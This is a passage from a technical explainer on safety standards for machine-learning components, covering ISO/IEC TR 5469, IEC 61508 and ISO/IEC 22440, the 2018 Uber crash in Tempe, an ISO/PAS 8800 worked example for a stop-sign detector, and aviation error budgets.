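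Suppose that a conventional light curtain, a row of light beams in front of the press, stops the machine instead, and a network only checks the curtain's signal for signs of wear. This is level A2. ISO and the IEC give diagnosis as the example for this level, but add that the evaluation can change if safety depends on the diagnosis. With invented figures, the curtain might have 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If the network detects 90 per cent of them early enough for the controller to stop the press safely, 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour remain, which is in the SIL 3 range. If it actually detects only 60 per cent, 2 × 10⁻⁷ remain, which is SIL 2. A manufacturer that includes the diagnosis in this calculation relies on the network for safety, even though the network does not detect hands.

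A third network might adjust the feed rate to increase output. It is at level D if it runs on a separate computer and fixed limits keep its commands within the range that the safety function can handle. It can then belong to any class and continue to learn. But the separation also has to prevent indirect effects. If faster feeding causes more jams, operators will reach into the press more often, so the network will change how often the safety function has to act (its demand rate). ISO and the IEC give this effect as an example of level C.

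Such an effect can be large. If an optimiser runs a chemical reactor closer to its pressure limit and raises the demands on the emergency shutdown system from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, hazardous events become five times as frequent, even though the shutdown system is unchanged.

### From three stages to acceptance criteria

For a Class II component, developers have to work out the additional requirements and decide when they have met them. ISO/IEC TR 5469 organises this work around three stages in an AI system: data acquisition, knowledge induction and output generation. Knowledge induction includes training and draws on human expertise. Output generation includes inference.

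Developers first choose desirable properties for each stage, such as robustness. They divide each property into topics, select methods for each topic and set criteria for accepting the results, with numerical thresholds where possible. They then have to argue that meeting all these criteria makes the overall risk acceptable under a principle that does not depend on the technology. For example, ALARP requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, while GAMAB, a French abbreviation, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones.

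The warehouse robot in Annex B illustrates the procedure. Its cameras supply images to a network that estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Ordinary software converts these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and stops the motors if necessary. The network is the only learned component, and it is at level A1.

One desirable property is verifiability, which applies to training and to output generation. It raises questions such as what counts as a correct output, how the network's results relate to existing standards for safety sensors, and when verification is complete. To assess whether outputs are correct, ISO and the IEC suggest measuring performance for pixels, images, image sequences and the whole data set. A single measure could hide a dangerous error. In a 640 by 480 image, a person's leg might cover 2,000 of the 307,200 pixels.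 A network that gets only the leg wrong is correct for more than 99 per cent of the pixels, but the robot may still hit the person.

The example does not specify an acceptable error rate for the network. Elsewhere, ISO and the IEC advise deriving the size of the test set from the target failure rate and the required confidence. The calculation is the same as for failure-free hours of operation. If p is the highest acceptable probability of missing a person in an image, 95 per cent confidence requires about 3/p independent images without a miss. A limit of one miss in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 images without a miss. The calculation is valid only if the test images are sufficiently similar to those in operation, as ISO and the IEC also point out.

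The hazard analysis determines what the test images should show. For the press, developers would check four things:

- whether the data include every hazardous scenario, such as a hand under the press;
- whether they include its reasonable variations, such as gloves, long sleeves and hands holding tools;
- whether there are enough images of each situation, and whether they are diverse enough;
- whether the network gives stable answers when details such as the lighting change.

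Testing every combination of such details soon becomes impractical. Five attributes with four possible values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. For applications with medium requirements, Annex C suggests that every pair of values should in principle occur together at least once. Sixteen well-chosen combinations can achieve this, but they may miss an error that occurs only when three values coincide, such as a dark glove, a dark workpiece and low light. For high requirements, Annex C leaves developers to decide whether to also cover combinations of three or more values.

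### Relying on the network or guarding it

The scheme permits two approaches. A manufacturer can let the learned component perform the safety function and provide the additional evidence, as with the warehouse robot, or it can put a conventional safety function around the component so that an error in the network does not cause harm by itself. ISO and the IEC say the second approach effectively converts the component to level C. They also prefer an architecture that tolerates failures to improving only the quality of the AI.

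Guarding the network requires less new evidence because engineers can develop the guard under IEC 61508. But the guard works only if conventional technology can recognise the danger. A light curtain reacts to any object, which is enough if nothing should enter the press while it is moving. If the operator has to feed metal through the curtain during operation, the guard must distinguish the metal from a hand, and engineers might have chosen a network because it can do this.

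A person can also act as the guard by approving the system's decisions or taking over in an emergency. ISO and the IEC warn that this sometimes adds risk. In their example, an automated car slows on black ice, and a driver who has not noticed the ice takes control because the car seems too cautious.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a network during operation and falls back on a simple action, such as cutting the power, when it detects a problem. Clause 10.2 describes monitors for inputs, outputs and the network's internal state.

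An input monitor checks for images unlike those in the training data, because developers can't verify how the network will respond to them. Limits on individual features are unlikely to be enough. For example, if the training data contain only bare hands in bright light and gloved hands in dim light, a bare hand in dim light is within the limits for both features, even though that combination isn't in the data.

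An output monitor compares the network's answers with known limits or with a second model, so it can also catch errors on familiar inputs. A monitor of the internal state can use the network's confidence, but networks often give wrong answers with high confidence.

The monitor may also be a learned component, such as a small network that predicts how reliable a larger network's output is. Developers then have to justify relying on the monitor by considering how independent the two are. If both learned from the same images, they may have the same gaps.

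Voting among several networks raises a similar problem, because the networks may miss the same people. Suppose two networks each miss 1 per cent of people, and a robot stops if either one detects somebody. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same person in 0.01 per cent of cases. If half of each network's misses are shared, the figure is 0.5 per cent, fifty times as high. ISO and the IEC recommend using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware to reduce this overlap. They also suggest using simulation to show that no single cause can make both networks fail at once, which is known as a common-cause failure. But a simulation can provide evidence only for the situations it includes.

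### Safety cages and their price

A safety cage, like the safety envelope that Salay and Czarnecki recommended, leaves the network in control within limits. For example, a learned controller might choose the speed v of a warehouse robot while a conventional laser scanner measures the distance d to the nearest object ahead. If the robot reacts after t seconds and brakes with deceleration a, its stopping distance is

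s = vt + v²/(2a)

A conventional program can limit v so that s never exceeds d. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and an object 3 metres away, the limit is about 2.6 metres per second.

This is safe if the object is a shelf. But a person might walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second for the t + v/a seconds the robot takes to stop. Allowing for that distance reduces the limit to about 1.3 metres per second. The scanner can't distinguish a person from a shelf, so the cage has to apply the lower limit to both.

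In a crowded warehouse, the robot would travel at the limit most of the time, whatever speed the network output. ISO and the IEC say more generally that when limits are too simple, the network's behaviour mimics the limiter and the benefit of using machine learning disappears. To allow 2.6 metres per second near shelves, the cage would have to recognise people. If it used a neural network to do so, that network would be part of the safety function, at level A1, and the manufacturer would need the additional evidence after all.

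Momentum causes another difficulty. Limiting the command is not enough by itself, because the robot does not slow down as soon as the command changes. ISO and the IEC refer to barrier functions, a method from control theory for identifying the states from which a system can remain safe. For the robot approaching a shelf, a suitable function is

h = d − vt − v²/(2a)

As long as h is positive, the robot can stop in time, so the network may choose the speed. When h falls to zero, a conventional controller applies the brakes. ISO and the IEC note that safe regions calculated this way are typically conservative, so the method can restrict a network more than necessary.

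A technical supervisor may not be feasible for highly complex decisions or for systems that have learned new behaviour. The manufacturer then has to rely on evidence about the network or leave the decision to a person.

### Ladkin's objection about adaptive flight control

In the early 2000s, NASA flew the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter, with an adaptive flight control system. A neural network received the same sensor data as the conventional controller and modified its commands. The system was meant to let the pilot keep flying normally if the aircraft lost some control surfaces, for instance through battle damage. Such adaptive controllers can keep adjusting their parameters during flight.

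In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 does not cover such systems. Ladkin quotes a passage that describes AI as a model combined with an algorithm. The model contains knowledge about the application, which the algorithm uses, for example, to make a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. On this view, the algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, and developers can often apply IEC 61508 to it.

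An adaptive flight controller is different because it contains the neural network itself instead of querying a separate model. It sends commands to the aircraft's actuators, and wrong commands can cause an accident. Ladkin considers the difference between a prediction and an actuator command irreconcilable.

Most of this objection does not apply to the published text. Ladkin seems to have used a draft at least in part, as he cites Section 7.2 for a passage that is now in 8.1.2 with different wording. The published version distinguishes the parameters, which contain the knowledge about the application, from the model, which is the formula that combines them with the inputs. Only the model without its parameters resembles a library. A neural flight controller fits this description, with its weights as the parameters and actuator commands as the output. Both versions give prediction only as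 an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges, so a controller that outputs commands contradicts neither.

The objection is stronger for a controller that learns in flight. After take-off, its parameters change from the ones engineers tested, and its commands affect the flight data it learns from next. The three-stage principle does not cover this case. Developers confirm the acceptance criteria during development, and according to a note, the diagram of the stages omits feedback loops for AI that changes the real-world situation.

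The usage levels do not provide for adaptive flight control either. The table allows learning in service only at level D, which is for components isolated from safety, and a controller that moves an aircraft's control surfaces can hardly be that. The same controller would fit at level A1 if its parameters were frozen. Ladkin is therefore right that the scheme leaves out adaptive flight control, but mainly because the scheme restricts learning rather than because of how it describes AI.

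Ladkin's own requirement is that an adaptive controller should be accurate for all inputs in its operational envelope. If the controller learns in flight, this must be true for every set of parameters it might reach. Ladkin cites Nguyen and Jacklin, who reported in 2010 that engineers were verifying such controllers with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs large numbers of randomly varied cases.

### The third edition of IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC 22440

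Ladkin also notes that courts and other organisations treat IEC documents as guidance on how the profession thinks things should be, whether or not the documents contain requirements. The third edition of IEC 61508 would give the three classes a more formal role. The draft scope of Part 1 that BSI published for comment calls them software technology classes. Under this draft, the standard applies to Class I software and, together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. It does not cover Class III software, although engineers can still apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it.

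The drafts were not fully consistent. According to an extract from BSI, the scope of Part 3, which covers software, lists all three classes and sets no condition for Class II. A note refers to TR 5469 and the 22440 series only for further details. BSI had invited comments on a later version of Part 1, whose list of changes describes the material on AI as a clarification of the scope. A manufacturer can therefore expect to find most of the detailed requirements for a neural network in ISO/IEC 22440.

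ISO and the IEC are developing 22440 through a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. Belliardi lists Audrey Canning and Riccardo Mariani as its convenors. Both also lead or co-lead teams that maintain IEC 61508, which should help keep the two series consistent. According to BSI's version of the original proposal, the project is needed because existing general safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes it difficult for industry to adopt AI.

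The project began as a single document containing requirements and guidance. In May 2024, ISO and the IEC replaced it with a series, in which Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. BSI reports no change of scope from the original project. The series differs slightly from TR 5469, however, and covers the use of AI to verify safety functions as well as to design and develop them. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, states that engineers should use the requirements together with the applicable functional safety standards, so Part 1 supplements IEC 61508 rather than replacing it.

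The available project entries describe 22440 as a technical specification, not an International Standard. The entry for Part 3, IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the comment period on the committee draft ended in April 2026. Belliardi's slides from May 2026 omit "TS" from the numbers of all three parts but include it for other specifications. The omission could indicate a planned change of status, but Belliardi also warns that numbers and titles may change.

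IEC 61508 is closer to publication. According to the IEC, voting on Parts 1 and 2 is due to close on 13 November 2026. The IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for approval in June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. That page may be out of date, because it also lists the earlier committee vote as expected in 2026, but the vote on Part 1 had ended by May 2025.

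On this schedule, the third edition could appear before all parts of 22440 are ready. If Part 1 is also late, the third edition will allow Class II software only if manufacturers meet requirements that ISO and the IEC have not yet published. Manufacturers could use TR 5469 in the meantime, but following it would not satisfy that condition.

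## An object detector taken through ISO/PAS 8800

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to intervene in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

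The software first classified the woman as a "vehicle". Using data from the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, it then changed the class to "other" (an unknown object) and back to "vehicle". It alternated between these two for about a second, then switched to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Without them, it predicted that the woman would stay where she was or, if the class remained the same for a moment, that she would travel along the next lane. It first predicted a path fully in front of the car 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

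Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its speed of about 44.6 mph. At that speed it would cover 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the system had tracked the woman for about 3.5 seconds before it was too late to stop.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks.

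### Performance insufficiencies and ISO 21448

A search for faults would not have explained the software's part in the crash. The changing classifications were a performance insufficiency, a hazardous limit of a function that works as built. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these insufficiencies and also insufficiencies of specification, where engineers build what they intended but the intention was inadequate. The rule that discarded earlier positions fits better as an insufficiency of specification. Uber changed the rule after the crash, and no amount of extra training data would have had the same effect.

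SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten* (2022), the Swedish edition of the standard, excludes cybersecurity threats and faults covered by ISO 26262, among other things. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so an analysis for a production car would have to consider a driver who stops watching the road.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can write specific tests for known hazardous scenarios, and the standard has separate clauses on verifying the sensors, the planning algorithms, the actuators and the whole system. They can't write specific tests for unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3 in an ISO draft), so they drive or simulate many varied situations and estimate the remaining risk from the problems they find. They can then treat the scenarios they have found as known. The scenario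 in Tempe was hardly unknown, since Uber's software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, provided it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, with a focus on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification and applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its term for a performance insufficiency in an AI component is "output insufficiency". The following table shows the division of work for a network that detects stop signs.

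| Cause of a missed stop sign | Where the requirements come from |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changes one of the network's parameters | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error distorts images before they reach the network | ISO 26262 |
| The network works as trained but misses signs in fog | ISO 21448, extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Someone alters the sign to deceive the network | Cybersecurity standards |

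Not every system needs all three safety documents. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, so it does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, but ISO/PAS 8800 does. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a network that estimates the charge left in a battery. Its first step is to decide which parts of the system can remain under ISO 26262 alone.

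According to ISO, the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too quickly, for ISO/PAS 8800 to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Its requirements mostly concern what a team must define, justify and check. The team chooses the numbers and defends them in an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI system. The specification also leaves the hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

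### From a missed stop sign to a percentage

BSI published a worked example of this process in January 2025. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a learned traffic-sign detector from its safety requirements to its verification. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, belongs to the BSI committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee behind the specification, so the example is not an independent trial.

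The detector receives images from a video camera. Ordinary software first adjusts the brightness, removes noise and rejects unusable images, such as those from a damaged camera. The network then draws a box around each sign and assigns it a class. A database combines the results with information from other sources, and a decision component controls the car.

At vehicle level, a missed stop sign may lead the car to drive into a junction. A false detection may make it brake for no reason, so that another car hits it from behind. A sign in the wrong position may lead it to obey a sign meant for another road. The vehicle's safety engineers determine how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, but Hawkins does not give the figure. The network has to meet three safety requirements:

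- SR1: it correctly detects stop signs on the car's planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign on the path, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The 80-metre figure depends on assumptions about speed and braking. A car travelling at 16 m/s (about 36 mph) can stop within 80 metres if it reacts after one second and brakes at 2 m/s², as on a slippery road. To stop in the same distance from 60 mph, it would need to brake at almost 7 m/s², the limit Uber set for emergencies. Hawkins mentions maximum speed and worst-case braking performance as inputs but gives no values for them.

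The 95 per cent figure is harder to relate to missed signs. If the car passes 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one, it can miss 2 per cent of signs. A camera that takes ten frames a second captures each sign in about 50 frames over the last 80 metres at 16 metres per second. If the network misses two or three of these at random, the car will still detect the sign easily. But misses often have a lasting cause, such as a branch in front of the sign. A network that detects 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none also reaches 95 per cent, but the car then misses 5 per cent of signs. To rule this out, the team would need a second requirement, measured in signs rather than frames.

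SR2 has two possible meanings. It may require the network to avoid a false detection in more than 99 per cent of frames. At ten frames a second, the network could then still report a nonexistent sign about once every ten seconds, and the decision component would have to filter out these false reports. Alternatively, SR2 may forbid the network from reporting a nonexistent sign with more than 99 per cent confidence, which would still allow it to report one in every frame with 98 per cent confidence. An assessor would have to ask the team which meaning it intended.

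### A requirement on the model

Developers cannot train or test a network directly against a requirement about missed junctions, so Hawkins translates the three safety requirements into two requirements for the model. MLR1 requires a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. MLR2 requires the model to meet that threshold throughout a specified range of conditions.

Average precision combines two measures. Recall is the share of real signs that the network finds, and precision is the share of its reported signs that are real. If developers lower the confidence at which the network reports a sign, recall usually rises and precision falls. With precision p as a function of recall r, average precision is the area under the curve:

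AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

The mean is taken over the object classes, and often also over several thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the true one. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) meets the threshold. The IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and the predicted one is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 of 2,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6.

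Meeting the limit of 0.90 does not guarantee SR1. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It satisfies MLR1 but fails SR1, which requires 95 per cent. Average precision cannot exceed the highest recall the network reaches, because precision cannot exceed 1. The limit would therefore have to be at least 0.95 to exclude this case. Even then, the developers would have to check recall at the confidence threshold the car uses.

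There is a similar gap between the IoU and SR3. Suppose the system estimates a sign's distance from the size of its box. A box that is 5 per cent too small in both width and height has an IoU of 0.90, but it makes a sign at 80 metres appear more than 4 metres too far away. Hawkins recognises that the team must justify the limit, and proposes to show that an IoU poor enough to violate the mAP also violates the distance requirement. The safety argument needs the reverse, that every detection outside the 1.2-metre tolerance counts as an error in the mAP.

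A single figure makes models easy to compare, and Hawkins describes the limit as an acceptable trade-off between the three safety requirements. At this step the team has to judge what is acceptable, and it could make that judgement easier to check by also setting separate limits for recall, false detections and position.

### Requirements on the data

MLR2 lists six conditions. Rain, fog and glare each have four levels, while ambient light, obscuration (how much of the sign is hidden) and damage to the sign each have three. Hawkins derives five data requirements from these conditions and from the car's intended use on British roads. The images, about 52,000 of them, came from roads in Germany and cover 43 classes of sign.

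| Data requirement | Hawkins's check | Remaining question |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | A different camera, but with comparable performance and the same resolution | How similar the cameras have to be |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | Staff removed irrelevant German signs | Where to get images of British signs that Germany does not use |
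| DR3: boxes that contain the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden | Training for staff, and random checks of their labels | How many wrong labels are acceptable |
| DR4: equal numbers of each sign in the UK regulations | Staff merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed limit signs | Whether the car has to tell the merged signs apart |
| DR5: samples of each viable combination of conditions | Developers added synthetic images, for instance of heavy rain | Whether the synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough |

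Fog illustrates how a hazard leads to a data requirement. The car must not miss stop signs (SR1), so the network must detect them at every specified level of fog (MLR2), and the data must therefore contain signs in fog (DR5). ISO/PAS 8800 requires this traceability between safety requirements and data requirements, which lets a reviewer ask for the foggy images.

DR5 is much more demanding than it looks. The six conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, but 52,000 images split equally among 43 classes would provide only about 1,200 images of each sign. Some combinations are not viable, but the team has to decide which ones, and one image of each remaining combination would hardly be enough. Hawkins counts images for rain, fog and glare separately, which can reveal a shortage of heavy rain but not of heavy rain combined with glare and a damaged sign.

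The German images also show why DR1 and DR2 alone cannot guarantee relevance. Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so signs typically appear on different sides of the image. Neither requirement covers this difference, and removing German signs from the data does not change it.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine data properties that teams should consider under ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means that no information leaks from the training data into the test data. Hawkins sets aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for internal testing. If developers picked these at random from a video, a test image might show the same sign as a training image taken a tenth of a second earlier, and the test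 would overstate the network's performance. Developers should keep all images of one sign, and preferably of one place, in the same set.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip manufacturer Qualcomm also give examples of numerical data requirements. One is for at least 10,000 training and validation images, all fully labelled. Another limits labelled pedestrians to those who are no more than 70 per cent hidden. A program can check both requirements, but meeting them does not make a dataset adequate. The paper does not derive the 10,000 from an error rate, and a vehicle can still encounter a person who is 80 per cent hidden behind a parked car, even if the dataset excludes such cases.

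### Choosing and building the model

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify their choice of AI technology and to take measures against the errors that remain. Hawkins chooses YOLO ("you only look once"), a type of network that finds and classifies objects in one pass, because developers have used it successfully in automated driving. Training starts from a network used in an automated truck, on the grounds that the two vehicles encounter sufficiently similar scenes. This saves computing time, but the truck's training data then also influence the car's behaviour. Hawkins applies the data requirements to the new images, and an assessor might reasonably ask whether the truck's training data meet them too.

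The developers then train many candidate models and discard those that fail MLR1 or MLR2 on the internal test data. They select a Pareto-optimal model from the rest, meaning that no other candidate does better on either missed signs or false detections without doing worse on the other. Several models can meet this condition. For example, one might miss 3 per cent of signs and report false ones in 1 per cent of frames, while another misses 2 per cent of signs and reports false ones in 2 per cent of frames. The developers have to decide whether to accept more unnecessary braking in order to miss fewer signs, and record their reasons in a development log.

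The design around the network provides some protection. The software that prepares the images can reject a bad one and trigger a safe state, and the car can combine detections with its position from satellite navigation. These measures correspond to the input monitors and redundant channels in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

### Verification in fog

People who did not take part in development create a separate dataset for the final tests. They add images at the extremes of each condition and images of combinations that experts consider difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where real images are unavailable, they alter existing ones.

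ISO/PAS 8800 requires a pass/fail criterion for each test. Hawkins applies the criterion to the mAP over a set of images, so a network can pass even if it misses signs in some of them. This allows for errors, which Part 6 of ISO 26262 does not, but the team also has to show that the set is large enough to support the mAP figure.

The network is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins simulates fog by adding haze to the images and increases the haze until the network no longer meets the requirement. The main result is that the selected model, number 3b, keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

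Hawkins does not relate this level to the four levels of fog in MLR2, or compare it with the performance of human drivers. For a rough calculation, suppose that a haze level of 0.5 mixes each pixel equally with the grey of the fog, as common haze models do. In real fog, the share of a sign's contrast that remains at distance d is e^(−βd), where β is about 3 divided by the visibility. At 80 metres, half the contrast remains if the visibility is about 350 metres, but only 9 per cent remains if the visibility is 100 metres, which corresponds to a haze level of 0.91. On these assumptions, the test would show that the network copes with light fog at the distance SR1 requires, but would not show that it copes with dense fog.

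Uniform haze also obscures near and distant objects equally, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more. A team could check how much this difference matters by photographing signs in real fog at measured distances.

### Safety analysis

Hawkins covers a single iteration of the process and ends with verification, so the example does not include a full safety analysis of the finished network. In that analysis, engineers ask why the network might produce a hazardous output and how that would affect the car, and they can begin with the test results. The sign detector becomes hazardous in fog above a certain density because it can miss a sign. The cause might be a lack of real foggy images or the camera itself.

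Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four established methods for analysing the data. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement. By applying "no", the team might find that the data contain no signs in fog at night. Fault tree analysis starts with the accident and works back to its possible causes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a small error, such as a wrong label, and works forward to its effects. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies unsafe control actions, such as failing to brake at a junction. These can result from interactions between parts that each work correctly.

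STPA would be the most useful of these for a case like Tempe, where the changing classifications became far more dangerous because another part of the software discarded the earlier positions. However, all four methods depend on what the people using them know or can imagine. An engineer who has never seen a stop sign covered in snow may not ask whether the data include one.

Once the engineers know a limit, they can collect more images, change the design or add a requirement. Hawkins also suggests renegotiating the requirements with the vehicle's engineers, for example so that the car drives itself only up to a certain level of fog. This changes the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system should operate, and the car then needs a reliable way of measuring fog. Whichever option the team chooses, ISO/PAS 8800 requires it to report such limits to the engineers responsible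 for the vehicle.

### The assurance argument

Hawkins builds the argument for the detector in five fragments, one for each group of activities: the safety requirements, the model requirements, the data, the training and the verification. The argument depends on three linked claims. The first is that the car is safe enough with respect to stop signs if the network meets SR1 to SR3. The second is that the network meets SR1 to SR3 if it meets MLR1 and MLR2. The third is that the verification results show that it meets both, provided that the verification data are adequate.

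Documents such as test reports and labelling records support individual claims, but the links between claims need separate justification. The detector with an average precision of 0.90 and a recall of 90 per cent could have flawless records for training, data and tests, yet its argument would still fail at the link between MLR1 and SR1. An assessor should therefore spend at least as much time on the links as on the records.

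*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 treats the argument as an activity that spans the whole life of the system. This is sensible because small changes can invalidate a claim. For example, if the manufacturer replaces the camera with a cheaper model, the evidence for DR1 no longer applies, even if the network is unchanged.

The use case resembles AMLAS, an earlier method from York for arguing that a machine learning component is safe. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that AMLAS concentrates on development and requires engineers to fill in its argument templates by hand, which could become impractical for vehicles with many learned components. Both objections also apply to Hawkins's example, which already needs ten requirements for one network and one type of sign.

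### Monitoring in service

ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on operation, which covers collecting data from vehicles in use, evaluating risk in the field and periodically reviewing the assurance argument. A team that retrains the network must also validate and approve it again before release. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists insufficiencies found in operation among the sources of new AI safety requirements, so the process can return to its first step.

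Finding these insufficiencies is difficult because nobody labels the images that a customer's car takes. Abbaspour and colleagues describe three signals that need no labels: a change in the distribution of the network's inputs, a fall in its confidence, and alarms from detectors that look for images unlike the training data. All three can indicate that conditions have changed, but none shows that the network has missed a particular sign. To find a missed sign, the manufacturer needs a second source of information. It could compare detections with a map of stop signs, or look for junctions where most cars in the fleet detect a sign and one does not.

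Monitoring can also protect the car directly. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor called FAME, which applies formally specified rules and keeps records that connect each alarm to a safety goal. Such a monitor depends on someone writing a useful rule. One such rule is that a sign does not disappear as the car approaches it, but this does not help if the network never detected the sign.

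### Whether the data represent the road

Every figure in the argument is about a set of images, and it applies to the road only as far as the images represent the road. Suppose that one stop sign in 1,000 has a kind of damage that appears nowhere in the data, and the network always misses signs damaged this way. Testing will not reveal the problem, even with ten times as many images from the same source. A car that passes 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles will miss a damaged one about once every 20,000 miles. In a year, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 10,000 miles will miss about 5,000.

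Abbaspour and colleagues checked well-known public datasets against the nine data properties. They found only partial evidence of representativeness for KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and no evidence of independence for nuScenes and Waymo. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a dataset's reputation as evidence that it has these properties. The result does not show that manufacturers' own data have the same gaps, because researchers use these datasets mainly to compare perception methods.

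Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team defines the range of inputs, analyses the data for gaps, reports the known limits, adds protection around the network and keeps improving the data with what it finds in service. In the example of the damaged signs, good fleet monitoring would probably reveal the problem within weeks. But the first misses would happen on public roads, so the protection around the network has to be good enough to make them survivable. The specification leaves each team to justify when its data are representative enough to start.

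### Criticisms and revision

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to divide the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for its components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this assumption does not hold for level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The use case supports this criticism. Hawkins refers to a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles but gives neither the number nor the calculation that turns it into the figure of 95 per cent of frames, although every later requirement depends on that figure.

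*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a newer technology, large language models in vehicles, and builds a safety argument about the model responding too slowly to steer in time. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a system acts in accordance with human values. A carmaker that buys a language model may also have no access to its internal characteristics, which makes it hard to produce the evidence Hawkins provides for a sign detector. These gaps are unsurprising, since ISO says the specification covers the principles of established and well-understood classes of machine learning and does not focus on the details of specific methods.

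ISO now lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, less than two years after publication. ISO is also reviewing ISO 21448, according to BSI's catalogue.

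## The error rate allowed to a detector in an aircraft braking system

Hawkins's stop-sign detector had to be right in 95 per cent of frames, but the use case did not show how that figure follows from the number of signs a car may miss. Pai (2025), who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, carries out this step for an aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The paper derives a miss rate for single images and a size for the test set from the probability of failure that aviation guidance allows.

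### The warning and its safety objective

The system detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxies, to help keep the crew from entering a taxiway from the wrong direction or straying onto a road. A deep neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a sign. Ordinary software combines the results, and a controller warns the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves automatic braking out of the analysis. The pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves, and the warning helps if they are distracted.

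Aviation engineers rate each failure condition, their term for a hazard, by its severity. A malfunction of the warning rates as minor, the category for effects such as a slight reduction in safety margins, so the target is fairly lenient. Regulatory guidance allows a minor failure condition an average probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai calls such a limit a quantitative safety objective. A system that braked without the pilot could do more harm when it failed, and might need a much lower limit.

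Pai takes the system and most of its figures from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues. Their fault tree, which divides the objective among the possible causes, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the learned component misses. The objective of 10⁻³ per hour comes to 4 × 10⁻³ over an average four-hour flight, so the component gets about a tenth of the total. An average flight passes two signs, which halves the component's share to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this limit per flight or taxi operation, but the halving only makes sense if the limit applies to each sign.

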